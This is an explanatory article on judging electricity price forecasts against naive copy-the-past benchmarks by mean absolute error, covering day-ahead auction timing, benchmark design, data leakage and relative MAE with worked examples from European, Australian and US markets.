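# Judging electricity price forecasts against naive benchmarks by mean absolute error

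## Which electricity prices are forecast, and what is known when the forecast is made?

Electricity price forecasting means predicting the prices at which generators, suppliers and traders buy and sell power on wholesale markets. The field dates from the early 1990s, when the United Kingdom and Scandinavia opened their power sectors to competition. Most studies look no more than 48 hours ahead. *Forecasting Electricity Prices* (Maciejowska, Uniejewski and Weron, 2022) attributes this to the price's short-term behaviour, which is unlike that of any other market. Much of this unusual behaviour disappears when the price is averaged over a week or a month.

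Anyone who proposes a new electricity price model has to show that it beats a simple benchmark, usually a naive forecast that repeats the price from the same hour yesterday or a week ago. Accuracy is typically measured by the mean absolute error, the average size of the difference between forecast and actual prices, in euros (or dollars) per megawatt-hour. Interpreting the comparison requires some knowledge of how the price is set and what information is available when the forecast is made.

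### Why the price changes from hour to hour

Grid operators must keep production equal to consumption at every moment, and storage is still too scarce and costly to move much power from low-priced hours to high-priced ones. Each hour therefore has its own supply, demand and price.

In a competitive market, the most expensive plant needed to meet demand sets the price that every seller receives. Suppose a country needs 50 gigawatts in some hour. Wind and solar farms offer 30 gigawatts at close to zero, coal plants offer 15 at 70 euros per megawatt-hour (EUR/MWh), and gas plants offer 10 at 110 EUR/MWh. Wind, solar and coal together fall 5 gigawatts short, so some gas plants must run and every seller receives 110 EUR/MWh. If stronger wind adds 10 gigawatts while demand stays the same, the gas plants stay off and the price drops to 70 EUR/MWh.

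The key quantity in the example is the residual load, the demand left over after wind and solar. According to SMARD, the German regulator's data platform, a low residual load usually goes with low prices. When the residual load is high, gas plants set the German price in many hours, according to the Open Energy Tracker, a site that charts German energy data. This is why the average price rose from just over 30 EUR/MWh in 2015–2020 to 235 EUR/MWh in 2022, when gas was scarce.

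Electricity prices rise and fall with the working day because demand follows people's routines. They also differ between weekdays and weekends, when businesses use less power. Solar output now makes the daily swings larger. Electricity Maps' *Electricity Grid Review 2025* reports that German prices in 2025, averaged by hour of the day, ranged from 46 to 141 EUR/MWh, and that the gap between the highest and lowest price within a single day averaged 125 EUR/MWh.

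Spikes also make the series hard to forecast. These are short, mostly unforeseen jumps that can multiply the price by up to a hundred, and they tend to come when residual load is high and few plants remain in reserve. In early December 2026 Germany had a spell with little wind or sun, called a *Dunkelflaute*. Enkhardt (2026), in *Dunkelflaute lässt Strompreis auf Höchstwert von 994,19 Euro pro Megawattstunde steigen*, reported a top price of 994.19 EUR/MWh and an average of 558.05 EUR/MWh for Thursday 3 December, the highest daily average since autumn 2022. Enkhardt adds that enough short-term storage could have lowered those prices considerably.

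Prices can also be negative. Some plants cannot stop quickly, or lose money by stopping, so their owners will pay to keep running when wind and sun already cover most of demand. Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the German regulator, counted 573 hours with negative prices among the 8,760 hours of 2025, when the average price was 89.32 EUR/MWh. The European auction has a floor of −500 EUR/MWh, which the German price reached for one hour in 2023.

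### The auction by the clock

Most of the published forecasts concern the day-ahead auction, which sets the prices for every hour or quarter-hour of the following day. Forecasters write *d* for the day of delivery, so the auction takes place on day *d*−1. Most European countries hold it jointly, and NEMO Committee's *SDAC Fallback Manual*, from the body that represents the power exchanges, gives the timetable in Central European time:

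| Time on day *d*−1 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 09:30–10:30 | Grid operators announce how much power the lines between price zones can carry |
| 12:00 | The exchanges close their order books |
| from 12:00 | A common algorithm computes the prices, usually in about 30 minutes, and the exchanges check them |
| 12:55 at the earliest | The exchanges publish preliminary prices |
| about 13:05 | The prices become final |
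| 14:20 | Deadline for results; after it the joint auction breaks up and fallback procedures begin |

Great Britain and Switzerland hold separate auctions earlier in the day. In the joint auction, the algorithm combines the buyers' bids into one curve and the sellers' offers into another. Nord Pool's *Day-ahead market* explains that the price in each zone is where the two curves meet, subject to how much power the transmission lines can carry. Buyers who bid at least that price pay it, and sellers who asked for that price or less receive it.

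Delivery for the first hour of day *d* starts at midnight, 12 hours after the order books close, and delivery for the last hour starts 35 hours after they close. Bidders need the forecast before noon, so a forecast made on the morning of day *d*−1 must reach 12 to 14 hours ahead for the first hour and 36 to 38 hours ahead for the last.

The auction fixes all the prices for day *d* at once, so a forecaster on the morning of day *d*−1 already knows every price for day *d*−1. At ten o'clock on a Monday, for example, a forecaster predicting Tuesday's prices knows all of Monday's, because Sunday's auction set them. The latest known price is for Monday's last hour, which starts 13 hours later. All earlier prices are known too, including last Tuesday's. The grid operators' forecasts of Tuesday's demand and of its wind and solar output are also generally available. These are explanatory inputs, meaning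 data other than past prices, and they matter a lot because the bidders themselves have only weather forecasts to go on. SMARD's *Record high for solar generation in each quarter* calls the forecast figures "decisive" for wholesale prices.

The exchanges publish all of Tuesday's prices at once, at about one o'clock on Monday afternoon. Someone who treats the prices as one long hourly series may forecast Tuesday's 19:00 price from Tuesday's actual 18:00 price. The forecast will look excellent, but no bidder could have made it, because the 18:00 price wasn't available before the 19:00 price.

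### Trading after the auction

Buyers and sellers leave the auction with a plan, which they correct on the intraday market as the weather forecast changes. On EPEX SPOT, one of the large European exchanges, continuous trading for the next day opens at 14:00 or 15:00 depending on the country and can run until delivery. Matching orders trade immediately at their own price, so a single delivery hour can have thousands of prices. Most bids arrive in the last three or four hours before delivery, so forecasts for this market are made from a few minutes to about four hours ahead. There are also three intraday auctions, which work like smaller versions of the noon auction.

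In real-time markets, which are common in North America, the grid operator computes prices from the actual state of the grid as power flows. PJM, which operates the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, does this every five minutes and also runs a day-ahead market with hourly prices, according to its *Energy Markets*. A forecaster of real-time prices therefore gets a new observation every few minutes, instead of the one batch a day that an auction provides.

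### From one forecast to a test

The forecast origin is the time when the forecast is made, and the forecast may use only data available by then. The horizon is the length of time from the origin to the time being forecast. A multi-hour horizon covers several consecutive hours, as in every day-ahead forecast.

A real price makes this concrete. The highest German day-ahead price of the last quarter of 2025 was 407.21 EUR/MWh, for the hour from 19:00 to 20:00 on Tuesday 14 October, according to SMARD's *Records for solar and wind offshore*. Suppose that a forecaster had predicted 350 at ten o'clock on the Monday morning. The origin is then 10:00 on 13 October, and the horizon is 33 hours to the start of delivery. The number 350 is a point forecast: a single figure, with no range or probabilities attached. Its absolute error is

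|407.21 − 350| = 57.21 EUR/MWh.

A forecast of 464.42 would have had the same absolute error, because absolute error doesn't depend on whether the forecast is too high or too low. We can learn very little about a forecaster from one hour, because the forecaster may have been lucky or, on a day with an unusual spike, unlucky. Researchers therefore score a long run of forecasts over a test period, a stretch of data not used to fit or tune the model.

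Lago, Marcjasz and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices*, found that many papers used a test period of only four weeks, one from each season, and some used a single week. They object that a researcher can pick weeks that suit the model. Even weeks chosen at random can be unrepresentative, since a winter has both windy and still weeks, and the sample will probably miss rare events such as several power plants being under maintenance at once. They recommend testing on at least a year. Their own test periods last 104 weeks, or 17,472 hourly prices per market. They use whole weeks so that a hard-to-predict weekday does not count more often than the others.

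A model fitted only once can become outdated over such a long test. The German averages above show how far the price level can move in two years, and a model fitted before a move still uses the old relationships. Researchers therefore commonly refit the model every day. On the morning of day *d*−1, they estimate its coefficients from the most recent stretch of data, called the calibration window, and forecast all the prices of day *d*. After the auction, they record the errors. The next morning, they move the window forward by one day to include the prices just scored, and repeat the process. A test day's prices enter the model only after the forecast for that day has been recorded.

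Lago and colleagues give an example from the Nordic market, where their test period starts on 27 December 2016. To forecast 15 February 2017 with a 104-week window and daily refitting, a researcher fits the model to data from 18 February 2015 to 14 February 2017. With a 52-week window and no refitting, the researcher fits the model once, to the year that ended on 26 December 2016, and uses it for every forecast through December 2018. By then, its newest training data are two years old.

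Refitting a model re-estimates its coefficients, but other choices can stay fixed. For their neural network, Lago and colleagues chose the inputs and the network's design once, using only the four years before the test period, and then re-estimated its weights daily. If a researcher instead tries twenty designs on the test period and reports the best, the reported error will be too low, because the test period was used to tune the model.

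### From 24 prices a day to 96

The joint European auction used to set 24 hourly prices a day. Since the auction of 30 September 2025, for delivery on 1 October, it has set 96, one for each quarter-hour (NEMO Committee, *15-Minute MTU in SDAC Was Implemented*, 2025). MTU stands for market time unit, the length of time to which one price applies. EPEX SPOT (2025) published its first quarter-hourly results at 13:08 on 30 September, for 11 countries. Ireland is exempt and trades half-hours.

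The reason for the change is that wind and solar output shifts within the hour. Under hourly trading, a solar farm whose output rose steeply between eight and nine in the morning sold its average output for the hour and had to correct the difference quarter by quarter in the intraday market. The *SDAC 15-min MTU Information Package* (2025), on the website of the European grid operators' association ENTSO-E, also cites the fact that EU rules have moved the settlement of imbalances to quarter-hours.

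Most exchanges still accept hourly orders, and EPEX SPOT planned to keep publishing an hourly index, the simple average of the four quarter-hourly prices. Figures from before and after the change need to be compared with care. SMARD's *Net export of electricity in the first quarter* lists 172 quarter-hours with negative prices in Germany in the first quarter of 2026 and 176 a year earlier, but the earlier figure is 44 negative hours, each counted four times.

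Forecast errors have the same problem, though it is less visible. Suppose that the forecasts for the four quarters of an hour miss by +10, −10, +10 and −10 EUR/MWh. The mean absolute error is 10, but the average of the four forecasts equals the average of the four prices, so the hourly error is zero. This example is extreme, but averaging forecasts and prices over the hour can reduce the mean absolute error and can never increase it. A quarter-hourly error of 12 EUR/MWh may therefore reflect a better forecast than an hourly error of 11.

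Much of the published evidence is based on hourly prices, and will be for some time. The five benchmark datasets from Lago and colleagues, four from Europe and one from PJM, contain hourly prices from 2011 to 2018. They recommend testing forecasts on at least a full year of prices, which only became possible for quarter-hourly auction prices at the start of October 2026. A four-year calibration window containing only quarter-hourly prices won't be possible until the autumn of 2029.

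## Why are yesterday's and last week's prices the standard benchmarks?

An error of 12 EUR/MWh would be poor in a calm week, when prices barely change from one day to the next, but excellent during a *Dunkelflaute*, a period of little wind and sun. Researchers therefore compare a model's error with that of a naive forecast for the same hours.

### Four ways to copy a price

Let P(d, h) be the price on day d in hour h, with the hours numbered from 1 to 24, and let F(d, h) be the forecast made on the morning of day d−1. Forecasters use four copies:

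| Name | Formula | Price it copies |
|---|---|---|
| Last-value naive | F(d, h) = P(d−1, 24) | the latest known price, for every hour |
| Last-day naive | F(d, h) = P(d−1, h) | the same hour one day earlier |
| Last-week naive | F(d, h) = P(d−7, h) | the same hour seven days earlier |
| Weekday-rule naive | F(d, h) = P(d−1, h) if d is Tuesday to Friday; P(d−7, h) if d is Saturday, Sunday or Monday | whichever of the two the weekday calls for |

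The last-value naive draws a flat line through the whole of the next day, so it misses the daily rise and fall of the price. Lago and colleagues list only the other three as natural choices for day-ahead prices. The latest price is still useful for the hours just after midnight. Uniejewski, Nowotarski and Weron (2016), in *Automated Variable Selection and Shrinkage for Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting*, note that early-morning prices depend more on the previous midnight's price than on the price of the same hour a day earlier. When they added the midnight price to a small regression for the Nordic market, the error fell from 9.69% to 8.67%. (They divide each week's mean absolute error by that week's average price, which gives a percentage.)

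The last-day naive forecast copies yesterday's prices, so it keeps the daily shape and includes the effects of yesterday's fuel prices and weather. It is less reliable when the type of day changes. Prices are usually lower at weekends (El Mahtout and Ziel, 2026, *Electricity Price Forecasting*), so a Saturday forecast copied from Friday tends to be too high. The last-week naive forecast avoids this by copying from the same weekday, but its information is a week old.

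The weekday rule takes yesterday's price when yesterday was a similar day and last week's price otherwise. It uses last week's price for Monday as well as the weekend, because Monday is a working day that follows a Sunday. If the price from 8:00 to 9:00 is always 110 EUR/MWh on working days, 85 on Saturdays and 70 on Sundays, the last-day naive forecast is off by 25 on Saturday, 15 on Sunday and 40 on Monday, an average of 11.4 over the week. The last-week naive forecast and the weekday rule make no error in this example.

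Real prices also move for other reasons, which affect each benchmark differently. The next table shows the number of days on which each benchmark is wrong in this invented market, first in an ordinary week and then because of three events.

| What happens | Last-day naive | Last-week naive | Weekday-rule naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary week | 3 days (Sat, Sun, Mon) | none | none |
| Gas becomes dearer on a Wednesday and stays dear | 1 more day | 7 days | 4 days (Wed, Sat, Sun, Mon) |
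| Strong wind lowers prices on one Wednesday | 2 more days (Wed, Thu) | 2 days (Wed, next Wed) | 2 days (Wed, Thu) |
| Easter Monday has Sunday's prices | no more days, but it misses Tuesday instead of Monday | 2 days (Mon, next Mon) | 3 days (Mon, Tue, next Mon) |

The last-day naive adjusts fastest to a lasting change, the last-week naive slowest, and the weekday rule falls between them. A one-day disturbance usually causes errors in a naive forecast twice, first when it happens and again when the forecaster copies that day's price. The weekday rule is less regular because it uses each Monday's price twice, for Tuesday and for the following Monday, and never uses a Friday's. The German price of 407.21 EUR/MWh on the evening of Tuesday 14 October 2025 was the last-day forecast for the same hour on Wednesday and the last-week forecast for the following Tuesday. It was the highest price of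 the quarter, so both forecasts were too high.

Holidays produce some of the largest forecast errors, but there are few each year. Uniejewski and colleagues added a holiday term to their small regressions for three markets, and it changed the error by at most about 0.05 percentage points.

The standard rule forecasts Monday's price by copying last Monday's, but it could instead copy the price from Friday, the most recent working day. Uniejewski and colleagues tested a regression that includes Friday's price when forecasting Mondays and lets the weight on yesterday's price vary with the weekday. Its error was lower than the plain version's in the Nordic market (9.48% against 9.74%) and in Britain (8.26% against 8.38%), but slightly higher in a third, unnamed market from a 2014 forecasting competition. The evidence for using Friday is therefore mixed.

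None of the four naive benchmarks uses information about tomorrow. El Mahtout and Ziel give their models forecasts of demand, solar and wind output, along with gas, coal, oil and carbon prices. The benchmarks reflect these factors only through their effect on earlier prices. If wind output is forecast to double tomorrow, the last-day naive still predicts today's prices.

### Where the copies came from, and why forecasters keep them

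Copying a past price is the simplest case of the similar-day method, which forecasts a day's prices from those of an earlier day that resembles it. More elaborate versions take a weighted average of several such days. Early research on competitive markets already showed the daily and weekly repetition that makes this method work. In *ARIMA Models to Predict Next-Day Electricity Prices*, Contreras, Espínola and colleagues (2003) studied Spanish and Californian prices from 2000. ARIMA models predict a series from its own past values and past forecast errors. Plots of how strongly each price correlates with earlier ones led the researchers to include terms for 24 and 168 hours earlier. Their Californian model uses the changes in price since the previous hour, day and week.

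They reported average errors in Spain of about 5% for a week in May, 8% for one in August and 7% for one in November, and about 5% for a week in April in California. They called these reasonable, partly because neural networks had errors of about 10% in England and Wales and 15% in the Australian state of Victoria. But those figures came from other markets and other weeks. The paper has no naive forecast for the same weeks, so a reader can't tell whether the error for May in Spain was low because the model was good or because prices that week were easy to forecast.

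According to Uniejewski and colleagues, the weekday rule most likely entered the field in a 2002 paper on next-day prices by the same four researchers. Conejo, Contreras and colleagues (2005) then compared time series models, neural networks and wavelets on data from PJM. Uniejewski and colleagues cite both papers for the warning that models that are not carefully calibrated "fail to outperform the naive method surprisingly often".

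One of their own models barely beat the weekday rule in Britain. It is a regression on almost every past price that might matter, and its British version has 96 coefficients, which they fitted to 365 days of data. Its error was 9.72%, against 9.77% for the weekday rule, which copies a past price and has no coefficients. The regression did little better because it had too little data to estimate so many coefficients. In the same market, a regression with seven coefficients had an error of 8.38%.

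Weron (2016), in *Advances in forecasting of wholesale electricity prices*, reports cases where copying past prices gave lower errors than more complicated forecasts. In the Nordic market, the weekday rule had an error of 9.66%, while four variants of a more complicated model had errors between 9.95% and 10.05%. Weron also corrects an earlier paper of his own, which had put the naive error at 12.66%. With that figure, all four variants would have appeared to beat the benchmark. Copying past prices requires no fitting, but someone still has to program it correctly, and a mistake that weakens the benchmark is easy to overlook because it makes the new model look better.

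Anyone with the price series can recompute a naive forecast in a few lines of code and get exactly the same numbers, so mistakes in it are easy to find. A neural network's forecasts are harder to reproduce because they depend on its design, its training data and the random numbers that start its training, and few papers report all of these. A naive forecast also has no settings to tune, so researchers can't make it look weak by tuning it badly, which is a common problem with rival models. Weron's 2014 review, *Electricity price forecasting*, called for comparisons on the same datasets with the same error measures, and a benchmark that everyone computes identically helps with that.

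Among these naive forecasts, Lago and colleagues prefer the last-week naive because it is easier to compute than the weekday rule and, unlike the last-day naive, captures the weekly pattern. The choice affects the relative MAE, which is a model's MAE divided by the naive forecast's.

Past prices also serve as benchmarks because they help predict future prices. Uniejewski and colleagues let an automatic procedure choose from 107 possible inputs. The inputs with high explanatory power included the previous day's prices for the same and neighbouring hours, the price of the same hour a week earlier, and the demand forecast. So the last-day and last-week naive forecasts each use an input that a good model would use anyway.

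### Is the copied price available in time?

A benchmark, like a model, may use only what is known when the forecast is made. The last-day naive meets this condition in a day-ahead auction because the exchanges publish Monday's prices on Sunday, 23 hours before the order books for Tuesday close. Few other inputs are available that early. El Mahtout and Ziel have to use gas, coal, oil and carbon prices from two days before delivery, because closing prices for the day before delivery don't exist yet when bidding ends at noon.

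Real-time markets are different because their prices form only minutes before delivery. At 10:00 on Monday, a forecaster knows Monday's real-time prices only up to 10:00, so copying Monday's prices to Tuesday works only for Tuesday's first 10 hours. Forecasting Tuesday's 19:00 price this way would require Monday's 19:00 price, which is still nine hours in the future.

In such a market, the naive forecast must copy the price from an earlier day at the same hour, going back by the smallest multiple of 24 hours that is at least as long as the horizon. A forecast made on Monday at 10:00 for Tuesday at 19:00 has a horizon of 33 hours, so it must copy the price from 48 hours before the target hour, on Sunday at 19:00. The weekday rule must also change, because copying a Sunday price for a Tuesday breaks it. Tuesday therefore joins Saturday, Sunday and Monday in the group that copies last week's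 price. The last-week naive can be used for any horizon up to 168 hours.

The mistake is easy to make because a researcher who tests a model on old data has every price in the file. Shifting the column of prices down by 24 rows produces a last-day forecast for all hours, including the 14 for which nobody could have made one at the time. Unlike most leaks of future data, which make the new model look better, this one improves the benchmark, so a useful model may appear to fail.

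Finding the earlier price by counting back a fixed number of rows causes errors in two other ways. Clock changes give one day a year 23 hours and another 25, so a shift of 24 rows across either change lands on the wrong hour. Uniejewski and colleagues give every day 24 hours by filling the missing spring hour with the average of its neighbours and replacing the doubled autumn hour with the average of its two prices. The move to quarter-hourly auctions also means that a day now has 96 rows and a week 672. During the first seven days of October 2025, a last-week forecast could copy only hourly prices from before the move.

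### How hard is a copy to beat?

Copies are weak benchmarks in some periods and strong ones in others, and a short calculation shows why. Split each price into two parts,

P = M + X,

where M is the usual price for that hour and type of day, and X is the deviation from it on the day in question. The deviations average zero and have standard deviation s, which measures their typical size. Let r be the correlation between today's deviation and the one on the day that the forecaster copies. If r is 1, an unusually high price is always just as unusually high the next time. If r is 0, today's deviation says nothing about the next one.

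When a forecaster copies from a similar day, M is the same on both days and cancels out. What remains of the error is the difference between two deviations, X(today) − X(copied day). Its variance is

s² + s² − 2rs² = 2s²(1 − r),

so its standard deviation is s√(2(1−r)). The copy brings in the noise of the earlier day on top of the noise of the day itself.

A forecaster who ignores recent prices and always predicts the long-run average, M, has an error of X(today), with standard deviation s. When r is below 0.5, this is smaller than the standard deviation of the naive forecast's error, so the long-run average is the better forecast.

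A blend does better than either. It predicts M + w·X(copied day), where the weight w is between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the earlier deviation to carry over. With w = 1 the blend is the naive forecast, and with w = 0 it is the average. The variance of its error is s²(1 − 2wr + w²), which is lowest at w = r. The standard deviation is then s√(1−r²). Since 1 − r² equals (1 − r)(1 + r), dividing the blend's error by the copy's leaves

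√((1 + r)/2).

| Correlation r | Error of the copy | Error of the average | Error of the best blend | Blend divided by copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.63 s | 1.00 s | 0.60 s | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 s | 1.00 s | 0.87 s | 0.87 |
| 0.2 | 1.26 s | 1.00 s | 0.98 s | 0.77 |
| 0 | 1.41 s | 1.00 s | 1.00 s | 0.71 |

The table gives standard deviations, but the ratios carry over to the mean absolute error if the errors follow a normal distribution, because the mean absolute error is then about 0.80 times the standard deviation. With s = 20 EUR/MWh and r = 0, the average has a mean absolute error of 16.0 EUR/MWh and the naive copy 22.6. The average looks 29% better than the naive copy, although it uses no recent price, no weather forecast and no real model.

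The correlation depends on what is moving the price. Deviations caused by wind or cloud have mostly gone a week later, while those caused by expensive gas can last for months. Suppose that fuel prices account for 80% of the variance of the deviations and weather for the rest. If the fuel part is unchanged after a week and the weather part is gone, the correlation at seven days is 0.8. In a year of steady fuel prices, the fuel share might be 20% and the correlation 0.2. A model with 75% of the last-week naive's error is then only slightly better than the best blend, which has 77%. In the year dominated by fuel, the same model score would be much better than the best blend, which has 95% of the naive's error.

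Electricity prices have spikes, so forecast errors aren't normally distributed, and this can make copying the previous day's price look even worse. Suppose the price for a given hour is 90 EUR/MWh every day except one, when it is 410. A forecaster who always predicts 90 is wrong once, by 320. One who copies the previous day's price is wrong by 320 twice, on the day of the spike and the day after. The constant forecast has half the mean absolute error, even though it also missed the spike.

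The calculation also takes M as known, which favours the average. Real forecasters have to estimate the usual price from past data, and their estimate can become outdated. The average German price of 2015–2020, used as the forecast for 2022, would have been off by an average of about 200 EUR/MWh, while the last-day naive followed the price up. When M is outdated, prices stay far from it on the same side for months, so r is close to 1.

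### Cheap benchmarks that are harder to beat

An average over the last few weeks lies between the two extremes. To forecast a Tuesday at 19:00, the forecaster averages that hour's price on the last four Tuesdays. Averaging n weeks makes the noise of the copied days partly cancel. If every pair of weeks has the same correlation, the error relative to the last-week naive's is

√((1 + 1/n)/2).

Averaging over two weeks gives an error 13% lower than the last-week naive's, four weeks 21% lower and eight weeks 25% lower, approaching the long-run average's 29%. The gain doesn't depend on how strong the shared correlation is, so a high price level that lasts for the whole window doesn't reduce it. If the level moves within the window, the older weeks pull the forecast towards a price that no longer applies, so the last-week naive can beat the four-week average in a fast-moving market. The four-week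 average also dilutes spikes, since a single extreme Tuesday price enters the next four Tuesday forecasts at a quarter of its size.

The blend from the calculation above is just as easy to compute. Weather forecasters call the copy *persistence* and the long-run average *climatology*, and both weather and solar forecasters use a combination of the two as a reference. For electricity, a forecaster would estimate M for each hour and weekday, and r for each hour, from the calibration window alone. The small regressions that Uniejewski and colleagues use as benchmarks extend this idea by estimating the weights on past prices, which the naive forecast fixes at 0 or 1. They forecast each hour's price from the prices at that hour one, two and seven days earlier, the lowest price of the previous day, a demand forecast where one exists, and adjustments for Saturday, Sunday and Monday.

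Seasonal decomposition models apply persistence only to the slow-moving part of the price. In a model of this kind that Weron describes, the forecaster first fits a smooth curve to the logarithm of the price to capture slow movements. The curve can't be a fixed yearly cycle, because irregular swings from fuel prices, economic growth and long weather trends usually outweigh the yearly pattern. The forecaster then subtracts the curve and fits a small regression to the remainder, which contains the daily and weekly patterns and short-lived noise. To forecast the next day, the forecaster gives each hour of the curve its value from the day before, as in the last-day naive, and adds the regression's forecast.

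The smoothing has to be strong enough. In the four variants that lost to the weekday rule, the curve followed the price so closely that it included the noise, which the forecast then copied to the next day. The method does better with more suitable curves, and Afanasyev and Fedorova (2018) cite several studies in which treating the slow part separately reduced the error significantly.

Benchmarks based on averages, correlations or smoothed curves are harder to beat than a copy of past prices, but they are less uniform. One researcher may average four weeks and another eight, estimate the correlation from one year or from three, or smooth the curve more or less. Each choice changes the benchmark's error, so a researcher can make a new model look better by choosing settings that weaken the benchmark. Reporting a stronger benchmark alongside the last-week naive solves most of this problem. Anyone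 can check the error of the last-week copy, and readers can use the stronger benchmark to see how much of the improvement an average would also have achieved.

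## How is mean absolute error averaged over hours and compared with the naive forecast's?

The mean absolute error (MAE) reduces all the errors of a test period to one number. With P(d, h) for the price and F(d, h) for the forecast, as before, the MAE over N days is

MAE = 1/(24N) × Σ_d Σ_h |P(d, h) − F(d, h)|.

The inner sum adds the 24 absolute errors of one day, the outer sum adds these daily totals over all N days, and dividing by 24N gives the average error per hour. For quarter-hourly prices, 96 replaces 24. Every hour counts equally, regardless of its price or trading volume.

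The table applies the formula to four hours of a single day. Prices are in EUR/MWh, with each forecast's absolute error in brackets.

| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual price | 80 | 20 | 110 | 100 | |
| Model | 75 (5) | 30 (10) | 100 (10) | 105 (5) | 7.5 |
| Last-day naive | 70 (10) | 30 (10) | 100 (10) | 120 (20) | 12.5 |
| Last-week naive | 60 (20) | 40 (20) | 90 (20) | 110 (10) | 17.5 |

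As with quarter-hourly prices, errors can cancel if a forecaster averages the prices before calculating the error. The actual price and the model's forecast both average 77.5 over the four hours, so the model's error is 0. The last-day naive averages 80 and the last-week naive 75, so each has an error of 2.5. The last-week naive is clearly worse than the last-day naive hour by hour, but the two are equally accurate for the four-hour average. Which error matters depends on what a trader buys, since exchanges also sell blocks of several hours at one price.

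Averaging the errors with their signs gives the bias, which shows whether a forecast is too high or too low on average. Here it is 0 for the model, +2.5 for the last-day naive forecast and −2.5 for the last-week naive forecast. *EnergyBench* (2026), a running comparison of day-ahead forecasts for European power markets, lists the bias separately because a constant offset and random scatter can produce the same MAE.

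### Errors by hour, by horizon and by day

Because the order of the two sums doesn't matter, the MAE is also the average of 24 MAEs, one for each hour of the day, and the average of N daily MAEs. *The role of probabilistic load and renewable prediction* (2025) calls the breakdown by hour standard in electricity price forecasting, but Gani, He and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Time-Series Models Meet Volatility*, object that most recent studies give only the average over all the hours forecast.

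*A distributional modelling approach with application to electricity price forecasting* (Ciarreta, Muniain and Zarraga, 2026) forecasts Spanish day-ahead prices for 2022–2024 with several regressions that predict a probability distribution for each hour. The next table compares the most accurate version with the paper's naive benchmark, in EUR/MWh, and shows how much results can differ between hours.

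| Hour of the day | Naive MAE | Model MAE | Model divided by naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (00:00–01:00) | 25.59 | 11.48 | 0.45 |
| 8 (07:00–08:00) | 24.42 | 19.46 | 0.80 |
| 13 (12:00–13:00) | 25.59 | 21.79 | 0.85 |
| 19 (18:00–19:00) | 26.55 | 27.78 | 1.05 |
| 23 (22:00–23:00) | 21.91 | 17.50 | 0.80 |
| All 24 hours | 25.29 | 19.34 | 0.76 |

The naive forecast's error stays between 22 and 27 all day, while the model's ranges from 11 to 28. More than half of the model's advantage comes from the first six hours, and in hour 19 its error is larger than the naive forecast's. The naive forecast is also a weaker benchmark than the weekday rule, because it copies Sunday's prices for Monday. The model might have had a larger error than the weekday rule in more of the evening hours.

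The hourly figures also explain why one of the other versions has an overall MAE of 21.89 when the rest lie between 19.3 and 19.7. Its errors are ordinary in 23 of the 24 hours, but its MAE in hour 3 is 71.04, while every other version's is below 13. The reported uncertainty of that figure, 58.23, is as large as the excess, which is what a single extreme forecast would produce. To raise the average that much, the forecast must have missed by about 64,000 EUR/MWh, 16 times the highest price the auction allows. One forecast out of some 26,000 therefore seems to account for the whole gap, and limiting forecasts to the permitted price range would have prevented it.

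The model's errors may be low just after midnight because steady demand makes night prices easier to forecast, or because those hours are closest to the latest known price. The breakdown by hour isn't enough to separate these explanations, because with only one forecast origin a day, each hour of the day always has the same horizon.

Other evidence gives some support to both explanations. Ben Amor and Ziel (2025), in *Recurrent Neural Networks with Linear Structures for Electricity Price Forecasting*, found that their German model relies most on the previous day's last price, which matters most in the early hours and less towards the evening. This suggests that being close to a known price helps. In Spain, however, the model's error fell from 27.78 in hour 19 to 17.50 in hour 23, although the horizon grew by four hours, so the evening peak must come from the time of day.

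To separate the two effects, a forecaster has to predict the same hour of the day from different lengths of time ahead. Gani and colleagues did this in part for the five regions of the Australian market. They forecast half-hourly averages of the market's five-minute prices over the next 24 hours and over the next 48. Both periods contain every time of day equally often, so the mix of hours can't explain a difference in error. All nine of their neural network and linear models had a higher average error over 48 hours, by about 3 to 10 Australian dollars per megawatt-hour (A$/MWh). The longer horizon is the likely cause, although the 48-hour models also received twice as much price history.

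An average over the whole horizon can hide hours in which the naive forecast is more accurate. Suppose a model has an MAE of 5 in the nearer half of the horizon and 15 in the farther half, while a naive forecast has an MAE of 12 in both. The model's average is 10, lower than the naive forecast's 12, even though the naive forecast is more accurate in the farther half. If this pattern is stable, using the model for the nearer half and the naive forecast for the farther half lowers the average to 8.5.

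Breaking the result down by day or month shows how much it depends on the test period. *Cap-Aware Boosting for Green Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) tested a model on India's day-ahead auction for renewable power. The model's monthly MAE ranged from 238.7 rupees/MWh in February to 543.4 in August.

A single extreme day affects MAE more in a short test. If a model's daily MAE is 10 EUR/MWh except on one *Dunkelflaute* day, when it is 200, its MAE is 10.5 over a year but 16.8 over four weeks that include that day.

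### Dividing by the naive forecast's error

The relative MAE (rMAE) takes account of how hard the prices were to forecast. Both errors in the ratio come from the same test period:

rMAE = MAE of the model / MAE of the naive forecast.

In the four-hour example, the rMAE is 7.5/12.5 = 0.60 against the last-day naive forecast and 7.5/17.5 = 0.43 against the last-week naive forecast. A value below 1 means that the model's mean absolute error was lower than the naive forecast's. Only the benchmark differs between the two cases.

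Irish prices show what the division adds. Harkin and Liu (2024), in *Forecasting Day-Ahead Electricity Prices in the Integrated Single Electricity Market*, tested a range of models on each quarter from early 2020 to September 2022, with the last-day naive as the benchmark. This is how the best model did in four of those quarters:

| Quarter | Best model's MAE (EUR/MWh) | rMAE |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2020 | 7.50 | 0.61 |
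| January–March 2022 | 35.13 | 0.62 |
| April–June 2022 | 37.72 | 0.95 |
| July–September 2022 | 37.15 | 0.79 |

The MAE rose almost fivefold between early 2020 and early 2022, but the rMAE barely changed because the naive forecast's error rose by about the same factor. From the first quarter of 2022 to the second, the MAE changed little, but the naive forecast's error fell from about 57 to about 40 EUR/MWh. The rMAE therefore rose from 0.62 to 0.95, leaving the best model hardly more accurate than the naive forecast.

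The levels in the table are probably too favourable. Harkin and Liu picked the best model for each quarter with hindsight, and their inputs appear to include actual wind output and demand for the day being forecast, which bidders don't know in advance. These problems affect every quarter, so the change over time is more reliable than the levels.

The rMAE also helps compare forecasts across markets. Lago and colleagues' most accurate forecast had an MAE of 1.67 EUR/MWh in the Nordic market and 3.44 EUR/MWh in Germany. Its rMAEs were 0.40 and 0.38, so relative to copying last week's price it did slightly better in Germany, even though its MAE there was about twice as large.

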